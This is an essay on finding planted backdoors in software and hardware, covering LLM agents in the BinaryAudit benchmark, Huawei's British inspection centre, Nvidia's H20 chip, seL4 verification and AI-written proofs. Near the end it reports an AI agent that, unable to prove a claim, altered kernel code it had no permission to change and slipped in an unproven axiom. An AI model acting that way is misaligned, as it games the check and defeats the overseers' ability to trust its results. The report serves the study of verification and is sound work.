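Another system, *TrojanLoC* (2025), uses language models to classify hardware designs. According to the survey *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026), it scores 99% on a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. This is close to the 99.1% that the buyer above would need. But the developers built TrojanLoC on a collection of more than 17,000 designs with Trojans from four known families, so the score is weak evidence that it would detect Trojans from other families. The same survey describes a program that rewrites circuits to evade a different kind of AI detector, which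 looks for pirated designs. The program succeeds in 90% of cases.

VeriChat had a great advantage over the agents in BinaryAudit because it could check the design against the AES standard. The standard fixes the S-Box's output for each of the 256 possible input bytes and does not include a status light that depends on the key, so any such signal is wrong, whatever the designer intended.

### The missing oracle

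Few programs come with a definition as complete as the S-Box's. Let D(x, s) be what a program does with input x in state s, and A(x, s) the set of things its owner allows it to do in that situation. The formula B(x, s) from the beginning, "the program does something forbidden", then means

D(x, s) ∉ A(x, s).

An analyst with enough skill or a good enough model can work out D from the binary, but not A, because the binary doesn't contain it. This hardly matters for crashes and memory errors, since almost no owner wants them, so a fuzzer can use the same oracle for every program. But a backdoor can consist entirely of operations that the program performs every day.

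One BinaryAudit task uses a backdoor in the web server lighttpd. When a browser resumes an interrupted download, it sends the server a line called "Range" that specifies which part of the file it still needs. The researchers changed lighttpd so that it treats the contents of this line as a file name, opens that file and includes it in the response. Web servers normally open files and send them to visitors, but this change is a backdoor because it lets visitors read files outside the folder the owner meant to publish. In Quesma's *lighttpd backdoor detect open*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the backdoor in two of three runs, and every other listed model scored 0%. Opus 4.6 ran for two hours per attempt, longer than on any other task, and failed each time. The search for imported functions that exposed popen would not have helped, because any web server has to open files. ROSA would detect the change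 only if the most similar normal request did not open a file.

People disagree about such cases even when they fully understand the code. In 2017, Stringer's developers reported hard-coded login details in the software of a TRENDnet device, and later researchers listed this among known backdoors. Kokkonis and colleagues considered it for their own collection but rejected it after studying the code, because they concluded that it was a harmless workaround for owners who had left their login details empty. They disagreed with the others about A, although everyone had the same D.

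Some tools need a person to supply part of A. Firmalice, from 2015, looks for ways around a login, but an analyst must first mark the operations that only logged-in users may perform. HumIDIFy, from 2017, identifies which common service a binary provides and compares its behaviour with an expert-written profile. The profile for a web server might allow it to read and write files but forbid certain kinds of network traffic. HumIDIFy can detect behaviour outside the profile, but it misses a secret password because checking passwords is within the profile. It would miss the "Range" backdoor for the same reason.

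A narrower rule would catch the backdoor in the lighttpd server. If the owner specifies that the server may open files only in a particular folder, a test can check the rule on every request, and the operating system can enforce it even if no one has found the backdoor.

Language models can fill in A from general knowledge, which no earlier tool could do. Their training data describes dnsmasq, for example, so they can infer roughly what it is supposed to do. This probably helps them dismiss many harmless oddities, but it also led Opus 4.6 to dismiss the dnsmasq backdoor, because dnsmasq legitimately runs scripts. With open-source programs, a model can check its guess against the public code and documentation. The buyer of a closed product has to ask the maker what an undocumented function is for, and the maker may have planted it.

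## Governments inspecting Huawei equipment and Nvidia chips

The British government negotiated much better access to a closed product than most buyers get. From 2010, security-cleared experts examined the source code and products of Huawei, a Chinese maker of telephone and broadband equipment. In 2025, China's internet regulator asked the US company Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in an AI chip.

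### Inspectors on the supplier's payroll

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned and funded it, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, directed its technical work. Permanent staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. New recruits worked under escort until they received it, typically for six months. In 2017, three of them failed the vetting and had to leave.

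An oversight board supervised the centre from 2014, with the head of the NCSC as chair and a senior Huawei executive as deputy. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) sets out the board's rules. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say in disagreements and led the appointment of the centre's senior managers. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year.

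The NCSC approved the list of products to examine and wanted the centre to evaluate every relevant one at least every two years. The centre normally reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected network operators and Huawei at the same time. But in 2019, the centre found a flaw of national significance, and Huawei had to wait for the full details while the British side protected its networks.

The centre had few people for this work. In the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019), one member put Huawei's current software at hundreds of millions of lines. Andrew Martin, a professor of systems security at Oxford, replied that the centre had 38 staff, and that any multi-billion-pound business would be glad to solve its security problems with so few. If all 38 read 1,000 lines a day for 220 days a year, they would need about 24 years to read 200 million lines, and Huawei would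 have replaced much of the code by then. The analysts therefore depended on tools that scanned all the code.

### Several hundred flaws a year

In 2018, the centre completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators. Many were serious and elementary, such as default passwords and memory overflows that an attacker could reach from a public network. The NCSC took the centre's continued finds as evidence of its skill, although they don't show what share of the vulnerabilities it detected. The number of finds rose significantly in 2019, which the NCSC attributed to better analysis and a few badly written components rather than a further decline in Huawei's quality.

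The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* describes a version of a 4G base station's software that contained 70 complete copies of the encryption library OpenSSL, in four versions, and 304 partial copies. A later version of the software had only six complete copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some of them from 2006.

The centre also checked how the base station copied data in memory. Some standard functions copy data without checking that it fits, and Huawei's own rules required safer replacements. On one circuit board that handled outside communication, about 11% of the direct calls to one family of these functions still used the unsafe versions. In some places, Huawei's developers had also redefined the name of a safe function so that it called the unsafe one, which a reviewer who read only the main code would not see. The oversight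 board wrote that developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

The centre thus found signs that Huawei's developers had deliberately hidden something in their code, though apparently sloppy work rather than a backdoor. They plausibly wanted to satisfy an internal rule without rewriting the code. But someone who wanted to plant a memory overflow could use the same trick.

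The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) describes an even more ambiguous case. After the centre found critical vulnerabilities in equipment for fixed broadband lines, Huawei repaired them but also added a command that switched off the product's extra layers of protection. The board called this a "complete lack of security awareness" and blamed Huawei's poor repair process. That explanation may well be right, but the command would also be useful to an attacker.

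Martin told the committee that anyone halfway competent would make a backdoor indistinguishable from a mistake. The NCSC nevertheless stated in both 2019 and 2020 that it did not believe the flaws in Huawei's products resulted from interference by the Chinese state. Hilary Clarke reported in the South China Morning Post in April 2019 that the NCSC's technical director, Ian Levy, had called Huawei's engineering "very, very shoddy" on television but said he had found no evidence of malfeasance.

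The pattern of the flaws supports this view, since hundreds of stray copies of an old library are much easier to explain by disorder than by a plan. But the NCSC was judging only the defects the centre had found, so its statement does not cover any planted function the centre may have missed. A hostile state might not have needed a planted function anyway. The board warned that a range of attackers could exploit the flaws, and Martin agreed that whoever builds a system is always better placed to know where its weaknesses are.

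### Whether the inspected code was the installed code

In its 2017 annual report, *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre*, the board concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that any risks to national security from Huawei's role in critical networks had been sufficiently mitigated. A year later, the board could provide "only limited assurance" of this. One reason was that many Huawei products depended on outside software whose makers would soon stop supporting it. A more basic reason was that the centre could not trace the source code it examined to the binaries that the operators used.

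Let S be the source code in Banbury, C(S) the binary that the centre gets by compiling it, and b the binary that Huawei supplies from China. What the inspectors learn about S applies to b only if

C(S) ≡ b,

that is, if the two binaries are equivalent. Otherwise, Huawei could give the inspectors clean source code and ship something else. Even a perfect inspection is worth little without this link. Suppose the inspectors would find every backdoor in the code they receive, but a maker with a backdoor has a 30% chance of keeping it out of that code. A clean report then cuts the odds of a backdoor only to 30% of what they were.

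The centre first tried to establish the link in 2011 and failed because it did not have all the code. Huawei's headquarters had been giving it only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei delivered the code again by December 2017, and every new package contained more than the old one. Some of the best-placed inspectors in the world had therefore been working on incomplete source code for years. Huawei may have had an innocent reason for leaving code out, but the inspectors could not have confirmed that from the code they had.

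Having the full code did not solve the problem, because Huawei could not reliably produce the same binary twice. Its build computers contained remnants of earlier builds, some of its compilers gave different results from the same source, and components with the same version number had different contents. This made reproducible builds, which would have revealed a difference between two versions of xz, impossible. As a practical compromise, the NCSC was willing to accept binaries that were not identical as long as Huawei could easily explain the differences. But someone then has to judge each explanation, and a backdoor can be very small.

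By 2018, Huawei and the centre had managed to match one product, a unit for broadband networks. No British operator could install that version, because it needed other software that did not fit their networks. The annual reports show how the work continued:

| Year examined | Product evaluations | Builds matched to source | Board's overall conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | 1 | Limited assurance |
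| 2018 | 39 | 1 | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 42 | 8 | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 24 | 8 | No overall improvement in quality |

Eight builds were few compared with the number of versions in use. In 2019, Britain's four mobile operators ran five versions of Huawei's 5G base station software between them, and the centre had to analyse each one. Huawei claimed all five came from a global product line. The NCSC had seen no evidence of this, so it could not rely on inspections in other countries.

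Even a match, as the board pointed out, says nothing about whether the source is secure.

Huawei accepted the criticism. Its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* referred to a programme to improve its software engineering, with an initial budget of $2 billion. The board considered this no more than a proposed budget for unspecified activities. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) reported that Huawei had made good progress on particular problems, including the unsupported software, and its summary no longer used the phrase "limited assurance". But the centre was still finding issues that indicated no overall improvement.

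### Limits in January, removal in July

After almost ten years of inspections, the British government had not announced finding a backdoor in Huawei's equipment. It still restricted the equipment in January 2020 and ordered its removal from 5G networks six months later. The Oversight Board had no input into either decision, and its findings were only part of the reason for them.

In January, the NCSC (2020) advised operators to keep high-risk suppliers out of the core of their networks, where the most sensitive functions are, and away from certain sites important to national security. In the outer parts of 5G and fast fibre networks, such a supplier could provide at most 35% of the equipment. The NCSC gave several reasons for classing Huawei as high-risk:

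- Technical: its engineering quality was low and its processes were opaque.
- Political: Chinese law could oblige it to act against British interests, and the NCSC believed that the Chinese state had carried out cyberattacks on Britain.
- Supply: it already had a large share of the British market, and US sanctions threatened the availability and reliability of its products.

Only the technical reason came from the inspections. The political reasons would have remained even if the centre had found excellent code, because a government that can give a supplier orders can order it to change the code in the next update. The limits reduced the damage a backdoor could do, so they did not depend on finding one. The 35% cap balanced that risk against the risk that operators would come to depend on too few suppliers.

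The July decision followed new US sanctions that stopped manufacturers worldwide from using American technology to make Huawei-designed chips. Operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after 2020 and had to remove what they had by 2027 (Defence Committee, *The Security of 5G*, 2020). In a separate analysis of the sanctions, the NCSC expected that Huawei would have to redesign its products around other companies' processors or develop its own tools for designing and making chips. The centre would then have had to examine unfamiliar tools as well as new products. The NCSC thought it would be extremely challenging, and perhaps impossible, to gain confidence in such equipment.

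The sanctions also directly hindered the centre's inspections. The centre belonged to a Huawei company on the US sanctions list, so Huawei could not legally send it some of the designs and binaries it was supposed to inspect. In November 2020, the centre moved to a new company that was not on the list.

*The UK's New Way on Huawei*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that the July advice was not based on a new assessment of China's intentions. A government spokesperson quoted by Land Mobile said the sanctions made it "impossible to continue to guarantee the security of Huawei equipment". This overstated the earlier position, since the board had never guaranteed the equipment's security and had offered only limited assurance since 2018.

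In October 2020, Parliament's Defence Committee made a more political case, citing "clear evidence of collusion" between Huawei and the Chinese Communist Party apparatus (Fortune, 2020). Inspectors could not confirm or refute that claim about the company's loyalties by reading its code. The removal order also does not show that the equipment had a backdoor, because the NCSC's stated reasons would apply even if it had none.

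The government later ended the oversight committee and replaced it with arrangements inside the responsible ministry, although Huawei equipment remained in British networks, as TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports.

### China's questions about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China as a weaker version of its leading AI chips, to comply with US export limits. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia, told it to explain the risk of vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20, and asked for supporting documents.

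The regulator pointed out that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. It added that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Neither point shows that the H20 contained such a function. A command that switched off an H20 would have been evidence that other owners of the chip could test, but the regulator's announcement included no such evidence.

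Nvidia answered that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Taken literally, this does not rule out a chip that only reports its location. On August 5, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips contained no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. He argued that any such function would be a weakness that hackers could exploit too. This is a good reason for Nvidia not to want one, but outsiders still had to rely on the company's word about the H20.

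The tracking proposal was the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 to make smuggling harder. Within 180 days of the act becoming law, export-controlled chips would need a way to verify their location. Exporters would also have to report chips that ended up somewhere other than their intended destination.

One way to verify a location is to measure how long a chip takes to answer. A server at a known place sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a private key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives after time t, the chip is at most

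d = c × t / 2

away, where c is the speed of light. An answer within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Delays can only make it seem farther away, so the method can confirm that a chip is near an approved site but cannot show where a missing one has gone.

A function that a public law requires is not hidden, so it would not be a backdoor in the sense used here. But a Chinese buyer could reasonably ask what other commands the chip might accept over the same connection.

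Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and sales almost stopped. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow exports of the H200, a more powerful chip of the same generation. US rules issued in January 2026 required an independent laboratory to test these chips before export, but only to confirm their performance. Later that month, Reuters reported that China had approved a first batch of H200 imports. The approval would be surprising if the regulator had strong evidence of a backdoor in the closely related H20. However, trade negotiations and the demand for computing power may have influenced China's decisions about both chips.

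### Evidence a seller could offer

Nvidia could have shown the regulator the H20's design files, from which engineers derive the circuits. Inspectors could search them for a circuit that disables the chip. Checking that the chips match the design would be harder than the equivalent check at Banbury, because inspectors cannot recompile a chip. They would have to take it apart layer by layer, destroying it, and compare tens of billions of transistors with the design. If 300 randomly chosen chips all matched, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1% on the share of altered chips. In a shipment of 100,000, about 1,000 could still be altered, and the maker could send them all to one customer. Complete design files can also fail to reveal a secret, such as the one suspected in the certified Dual EC generator.

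Nvidia would be reluctant to give such files to a foreign government, so an independent laboratory could examine them instead. The British experience suggests that this takes years, and that the laboratory needs the complete files and the freedom to choose what it examines. Both sides would have to trust its staff. Someone could test the laboratory by planting backdoors, as Yee tested Pvote's reviewers by planting bugs.

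A third possibility is to publish the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. If the build is reproducible, buyers can compile the firmware and check that the chip loads the same version. They would still need to analyse the code, and they would learn nothing about the circuits underneath. Chips commonly accept only firmware that the maker has signed. This keeps attackers out, but the maker, or a government that can give it orders, could still add a new function in a later update. A buyer who refuses all updates avoids that risk but leaves known flaws unfixed.

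Buyers can also test the chip without the seller's help by running it on an isolated network and recording everything it tries to send. They will probably notice if it regularly reports its location, but the chip will behave normally throughout the test if its backdoor waits for a signed command, as the xz backdoor did. Measuring power consumption and computing speed might reveal extra activity, but a dormant circuit may use almost no power.

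An isolated network is more useful as a permanent protection than as a test. If the buyer blocks every connection to the outside, nobody can send the chip a shutdown command over the network, even if the chip would obey one. The buyer can then claim that no outsider can reach the chip through the network, which is narrower than claiming that the chip has no backdoor but much easier to support. British operators used a milder form of isolation when they restricted who could communicate with their Huawei equipment. Even full isolation does not rule out a function that starts on a certain date or one triggered by something hidden in the data the buyer gives the chip to process.

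## The seL4 kernel and proof for all inputs

Disconnecting a chip from the network limits the damage a hidden function can do, even if nobody finds it. Inside a single computer, the kernel limits damage in a similar way. It is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and decides which program may use which memory and devices, so a backdoor there would defeat every other protection. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, while seL4, which researchers in Australia designed to be small enough to verify, has about 8,700. seL4 divides up memory and processor time, passes messages between programs and enforces access rights. Drivers, file systems and network software run outside it as ordinary programs.

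In 2009, the developers completed a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code meets a written specification for every input. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the kernel took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. According to Böhme, the proof has 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of code.

### Comparing the code with the specification

seL4's abstract specification describes what the kernel may do when a program makes a request or a device interrupts it, but not how. It therefore supplies the set A(x, s) of permitted behaviours that the agents in BinaryAudit had to guess. With D(x, s) for what the code does with input x in state s, the theorem is

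∀x ∀s D(x, s) ∈ A(x, s).

A proof of this kind compares steps rather than inputs. Suppose, to take a simplified case, that the specification describes the pages of memory belonging to a program as a set. The C code keeps them in a linked list, where each entry holds the address of the next. Write R(a, c) when the abstract state a and the real state c describe the same situation, here when the list contains exactly the pages in the set. The developers then have to prove two conditions:

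- Start: R holds when the kernel begins to run.
- Step: if R(a, c) holds and the code moves from c to c′, the specification allows a move from a to some a′ for which R(a′, c′) holds.

By induction, R still holds after a billion requests, so the code never does anything the specification forbids.

Most of the proof effort goes into the step condition. Suppose a program gives back page p. The specification removes p from the set, and the code removes the first entry for p from the list. If the list contained p twice, one entry would remain, and the program could still use a page that the kernel might give to another program. To rule this out, the developers have to prove that no page appears in the list twice and that every other function in the kernel keeps it that way. Proving such facts, called invariants, is one reason the proof is so much longer than the code.

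Isabelle/HOL, a proof-checking program, checks every step of the 200,000-line proof, so nobody has to read the proof to trust it. The check relies on a part of the program that must be correct, which its designers kept very small. People still have to read the theorem and the specification.

### A hidden command in the kernel

Suppose one of the developers adds a backdoor that gives a program access to all memory if it passes a certain 64-bit value to the kernel. A year of random testing would have about a 0.17% chance of hitting that value. In the proof, the passed value stays an unknown, as in symbolic execution, and the comparison splits the step condition into two cases. If the values match, the code moves to a state in which one program owns every page, a move the specification doesn't allow. The step condition is therefore false, so nobody can prove it unless the proof checker has a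 bug. Developers attempting the proof would get stuck at the line with the backdoor.

A cryptographic check like the one in xz would not help the adversary. Testers can't get past such a check because they can't produce a valid signature, but the proof has to cover both results of the check and doesn't need an example of either. A trigger spread over several requests would not help either, since the step condition covers every state the kernel can reach. A buffer overflow planted as a deniable backdoor would also make the proof fail, and the developers would not have to decide whether it was deliberate.

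None of the searches in the earlier cases could support this universal claim. Rice's theorem does not rule out the proof, because people constructed it for one particular program.

The kernel's history is consistent with the theorem. The seL4 developers report that more than 15 years of testing and use have revealed no functional defect in the verified code, which is about 10,000 lines long. Over the same period, they found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, and others in unverified versions, such as the multicore one. This comparison is informative because the same project maintained and tested both kinds of code. Researchers who tested C compilers saw a similar difference. As of early 2011, CompCert, which has a correctness proof, was the only compiler they had tested that they could not cause to produce wrong code, after about six years of processor time spent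 trying.

### From the C code to the binary

The British inspectors at Banbury could seldom show that the binary in use was built from the source code they had read. For at least some processors and compiler settings, automatic tools prove that seL4's compiled binary behaves as its C code does, so users of those versions don't have to trust the compiler.

That matters because a compiler can plant a backdoor too. In his Turing Award lecture, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described how to build a compiler that inserts a backdoor into other programs and copies the code that does this into every new version of itself. Once the first such compiler has been built, its source code can be clean. If such a compiler added a hidden command to seL4, the binary would no longer match the C code and the comparison would fail.

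The developers also proved properties of the specification itself. It is thousands of lines long, so an author could hide a dangerous command in it, and code that implemented the command would still match the specification. The integrity theorem makes this much harder because it states that no program can change data without permission. A command that gave one program access to every other program's memory would make the theorem false.

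### Alice, Bob and non-interference

The developers proved confidentiality in 2013. It is harder to define than integrity because information can pass from one user to another without anyone copying it. They defined it as a form of non-interference, meaning that what one user does or knows must not affect what another user can observe.

Suppose Alice and Bob share a computer. Alice's medical record contains a 1 if she has a certain disease and a 0 if not. The kernel never lets Bob read the record, but both of them draw memory pages from a common pool. A malicious program on Alice's side takes all the free pages if the record contains a 1 and none if it contains a 0. Bob then asks for a page. If the kernel refuses, he knows that Alice has the disease.

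Write O(a, b) for everything Bob observes when Alice's data and actions are a and his own are b. Non-interference from Alice to Bob means

∀a ∀a′ ∀b O(a, b) = O(a′, b).

The shared pool violates this, since Bob's request succeeds in one case and fails in the other. At a thousand repetitions a second, Bob would receive a 256-bit encryption key in about a quarter of a second. Giving each user a fixed share of memory would prevent this.

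Showing such a leak takes a pair of runs. Neither run looks wrong alone, so a fuzzer that judges runs one at a time would not report anything. A proof that the code meets its specification does not rule out the leak either. If the specification lets the kernel hand out free pages in any order, the code could encode Alice's secret in that order and still meet the specification.

The seL4 theorem applies only between security domains, which are groups of programs that the kernel runs in separate time slots, and only if whoever sets up the system configures the access rights correctly. A further proof covers a program that sets these rights automatically from a written description, so that the system starts with the rights its designer listed.

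### Attacking a helicopter from its camera

DARPA tried this kind of isolation in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. Its contractors rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. At the start of the programme, DARPA's team of professional attackers could take over such aircraft fairly easily.

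On the helicopter, seL4 separated the components of an onboard computer. One component ran Linux and the camera software, which nobody had verified. In 2015, the attackers received access to that component and had six weeks to try to reach the flight controls from there. They could fully control the component, but they could not break out of it or disrupt the helicopter's operation.

On its own, six weeks without a successful attack is another search that found nothing, with an unknown detection rate. But the attackers were also attempting something that had been proved impossible under certain assumptions. The trial therefore mainly tested those assumptions, since a wrong access right or an overlooked connection between components could have let the attackers succeed even if the kernel was flawless.

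The attackers started with the same access as someone who had planted a backdoor in the camera software. The helicopter's owner can therefore say, without anyone having to search Linux, that a hidden function in the camera component, including all of Linux, cannot alter the flight software's memory. The claim does not cover a backdoor in the flight software, which would already have access to that memory.

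### Where the proof stops

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the code and equipment that the developers take on trust. On ARM processors, the kernel contains about 340 lines of assembly, code written directly as machine instructions, which mostly handles entering and leaving the kernel. Another 1,200 lines start it up. Together they make up about 13% of the kernel if the verified part has 10,000 lines. People have reviewed this code carefully by hand, but the Pvote experiment showed how much good reviewers can miss in 100 lines. An adversary on the project would put a backdoor there and leave the verified code alone.

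The proof also assumes that the processor works as its model describes and that nobody has tampered with it. Many disk controllers and network cards can write to memory without going through the processor, so a malicious driver could use one to overwrite the kernel. The owner has to verify the drivers for these devices or do without the devices.

Programs running on seL4 can contain any backdoor that their access rights permit. A login program that accepts a secret password would not violate any of the kernel's theorems. Neither would a program that uses Dual EC, because the kernel has no rule about who knows the secret number that makes the generator's output predictable.

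The best-known gap is timing, which the model in seL4's proof leaves out. To save time, a processor predicts which way a program will branch and starts running that branch early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the data it fetched may remain in its cache, the small, fast memory next to the processor. An attacker can measure which data now arrives faster and infer a secret from that. Researchers published this attack, Spectre, in 2018. Böhme counts it as a violation of seL4's confidentiality guarantee, although the theorem is still true of the model.

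Böhme uses this case to argue that people often learn which property they needed only after someone has exploited its absence. His more everyday example is Markup, a picture editor that Google added to Android in 2018. In 2023, researchers noticed that the files still contained the parts people had cropped out. A proof of Markup could easily have missed this, because someone would first have had to think of requiring that cropping delete those parts.

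The property is also difficult to state precisely. Closing the gap that Spectre exposed would require defining, for each technique that processors use to save time, what must not depend on a secret, and manufacturers keep adding new techniques.

Other guarantees failed because their assumptions did not hold in reality. Böhme describes how researchers studied two processor designs for running protected programs, both with security proofs. They identified nine assumptions behind the proofs, such as that all components use the same key size, and showed how to exploit each one. Another group found a false axiom in the proof of a verified compiler, which meant that a compiled program could compute the wrong answer.

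Böhme concludes that we must assume exploitable flaws in any sufficiently large system, although he counts seL4 and CompCert among the most secure systems. The assumption is sensible for large systems, but it doesn't refute the theorem about seL4's 10,000 lines. He recommends attacking the real system after the proof is done, tracing each successful attack to a missing property or a bad assumption, correcting that, and proving the theorem again. This should work well for accidental gaps, because researchers publish their attacks and companies pay for them. But somebody who has planted a backdoor in the unverified part has a strong reason to keep it secret, so the counterexample needed to correct the proof may never surface.

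Ordinary testing can still help check a proof's assumptions. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified program that checks safety certificates for small programs loaded into the Linux kernel. Its developers fuzzed it with about 64 million altered certificates, alongside an older checker that had no proof. They found several bugs in the older checker, while Keel never crashed or misused memory. They write that fuzzing "tests what the proof trusts", such as the compiler and the description of how memory behaves.

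### A kernel proof in 102 days

The seL4 proof took twenty person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, which explains why so little software comes with a proof. In early 2026, AI still did not look like an immediate remedy. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) includes a theorem from seL4 that experts prove in three steps. Two reasoning models identified its source but misapplied a standard technique, and they did not recover after several rounds of error messages.

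By autumn, two MIT researchers had used AI agents to verify a complete kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes their proof of xv6, a Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines. The proof took 102 days, including the time to develop the method. If both researchers worked on it throughout, that is a little over half a person-year, or about a thirty-fifth of the effort for seL4. The comparison is rough because the two proofs cover different properties.

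The xv6 proof goes further than seL4's in several respects. It starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel and a detailed model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, and it covers the start-up code, the assembly, several processor cores, devices that write to memory, and power failures. One theorem covers the whole system as a user sees it. If someone types "echo hello world", the only output the computer can produce is "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. Another result shows that unverified programs cannot corrupt the kernel, whatever instructions they contain.

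But Kaashoek and Zeldovich have not proved non-interference, so one program might still leak data to another. They also prove only that the computer never does anything wrong, which would also be true of a computer that did nothing. To show that theirs does something, they run xv6 and watch it print output.

The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it, and a bug in the official RISC-V model. A proof that relied on that part of the model would have been valid but would not have applied to any real processor.

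The researchers still did much of the thinking, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. One agent, unable to prove a claim about how xv6 allocates files, changed the kernel's code to make the claim easier to prove. On another attempt, it added the missing fact as an axiom, an assumption that the checker accepts without proof. The agent had no permission to change the official code, and an automatic list of axioms exposed the one it had added. The claim turned out to be unprovable because of a bug elsewhere in the kernel.

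Their proof has 1.6 million lines, about 240 per line of xv6, compared with 23 per line of seL4. Proof length no longer matters much, because a machine checks the proof.

### What the new proofs cost and cover

Other projects from 2026 give some idea of the cost. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), agents proved about 5,100 theorems about cryptographic code for an estimated few dollars per line of code. Verifying seL4 cost about $345 a line, assuming $150,000 per person-year. Part of the difference is that cryptographic functions usually have exact published standards and interact less than the parts of a kernel. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) estimates that costs fell by a factor of 20 to 40 for a collection of security programs that agents wrote and verified. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), several agents working in parallel moved the CompCert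 compiler and its proof to Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, in six weeks, though they had an existing proof to follow.

The largest project used no hand-written specifications. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs, made with the company Theorem, about 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had harnesses for fuzzing. A tool compiled each library with sanitizers and produced a theorem stating that the program finishes without crashing on every input below 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote the proof. If it found a real bug, it repaired the library and proved the theorem for the repaired version.

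OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof. The work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, some of which take inputs of tens of megabytes to trigger.

A backdoor planted as a memory error in code that a harness runs would make the theorem false, however rare its trigger. No amount of fuzzing could guarantee finding such an error. But the theorem uses the same oracle as the fuzzer, so a library that carried out an attacker's instructions on receiving a secret string, without crashing, would still pass.

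The theorem also covers only what the harness does. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that reads data in portions. It limits each portion to the total length of the data instead of the length that remains. If the data has 64 bytes and a program reads 40 twice, the second read goes 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, so the proof succeeds despite the bug. An adversary could read the published harness and put a flaw in code that it doesn't exercise.

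They propose harnesses that try every permitted order of calls, and have written them for 29 libraries. These are harder to prove because the library's state persists through arbitrarily long sequences of calls. They have published the harnesses as a challenge for others to prove.

Google DeepMind's proof about the messaging app Signal has a similar limit. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean to verify the app's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), which gives the figure as 6.5 million lines, notes that the verified program was a test harness for one-to-one conversations, not the whole of Signal's library.

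### Cheap proofs and missing specifications

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make verification mainstream because writing proofs is an ideal task for a model that sometimes makes things up. The checker rejects a bad proof and the model tries again. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from the verification company Galois, argues that if machines can write the proofs, defenders could rule out whole kinds of vulnerability instead of racing to repair each one. Mozilla's hope, by contrast, depends on finding every defect.

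The 2026 results bear out much of the prediction about cost. Kleppmann also thought it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker, but that claim calls for some caution. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a bug in Lean's core of the kind that can let a false proof through, and recommends several tests before relying on AI-written Lean code. Such bugs are rare, and a second, independent checker would catch most of them. Hidden axioms like the one in the xv6 project are even easier to detect.

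Maintaining a proof may take more work than writing it. *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026) had a coding agent build compiler optimisations in two ways. In one, the agent proved the optimisation correct for all programs. In the other, the compiler produced a certificate for each program it translated, and a checker examined the certificate. Proving took far longer, and every later change to the optimisation required changing its proof. A browser that changes daily would therefore need new proofs each day.

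The more serious disagreement is about what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that specifications and models are now the bottleneck, and Lim and colleagues agree. The developers of seL4 had long warned that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". *The Prover Is the Judge* describes a proof that was correct although nobody had specified the property that mattered.

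Few programs have a complete specification that everyone accepts. Compression libraries come close, and Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, one such library, follows the published standard. For a browser or a telephone exchange, somebody would have to write down everything it is allowed to do, and others would have to understand that specification. Böhme mentions that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed a week to understand seL4's correctness proof well enough to give two lectures on it.

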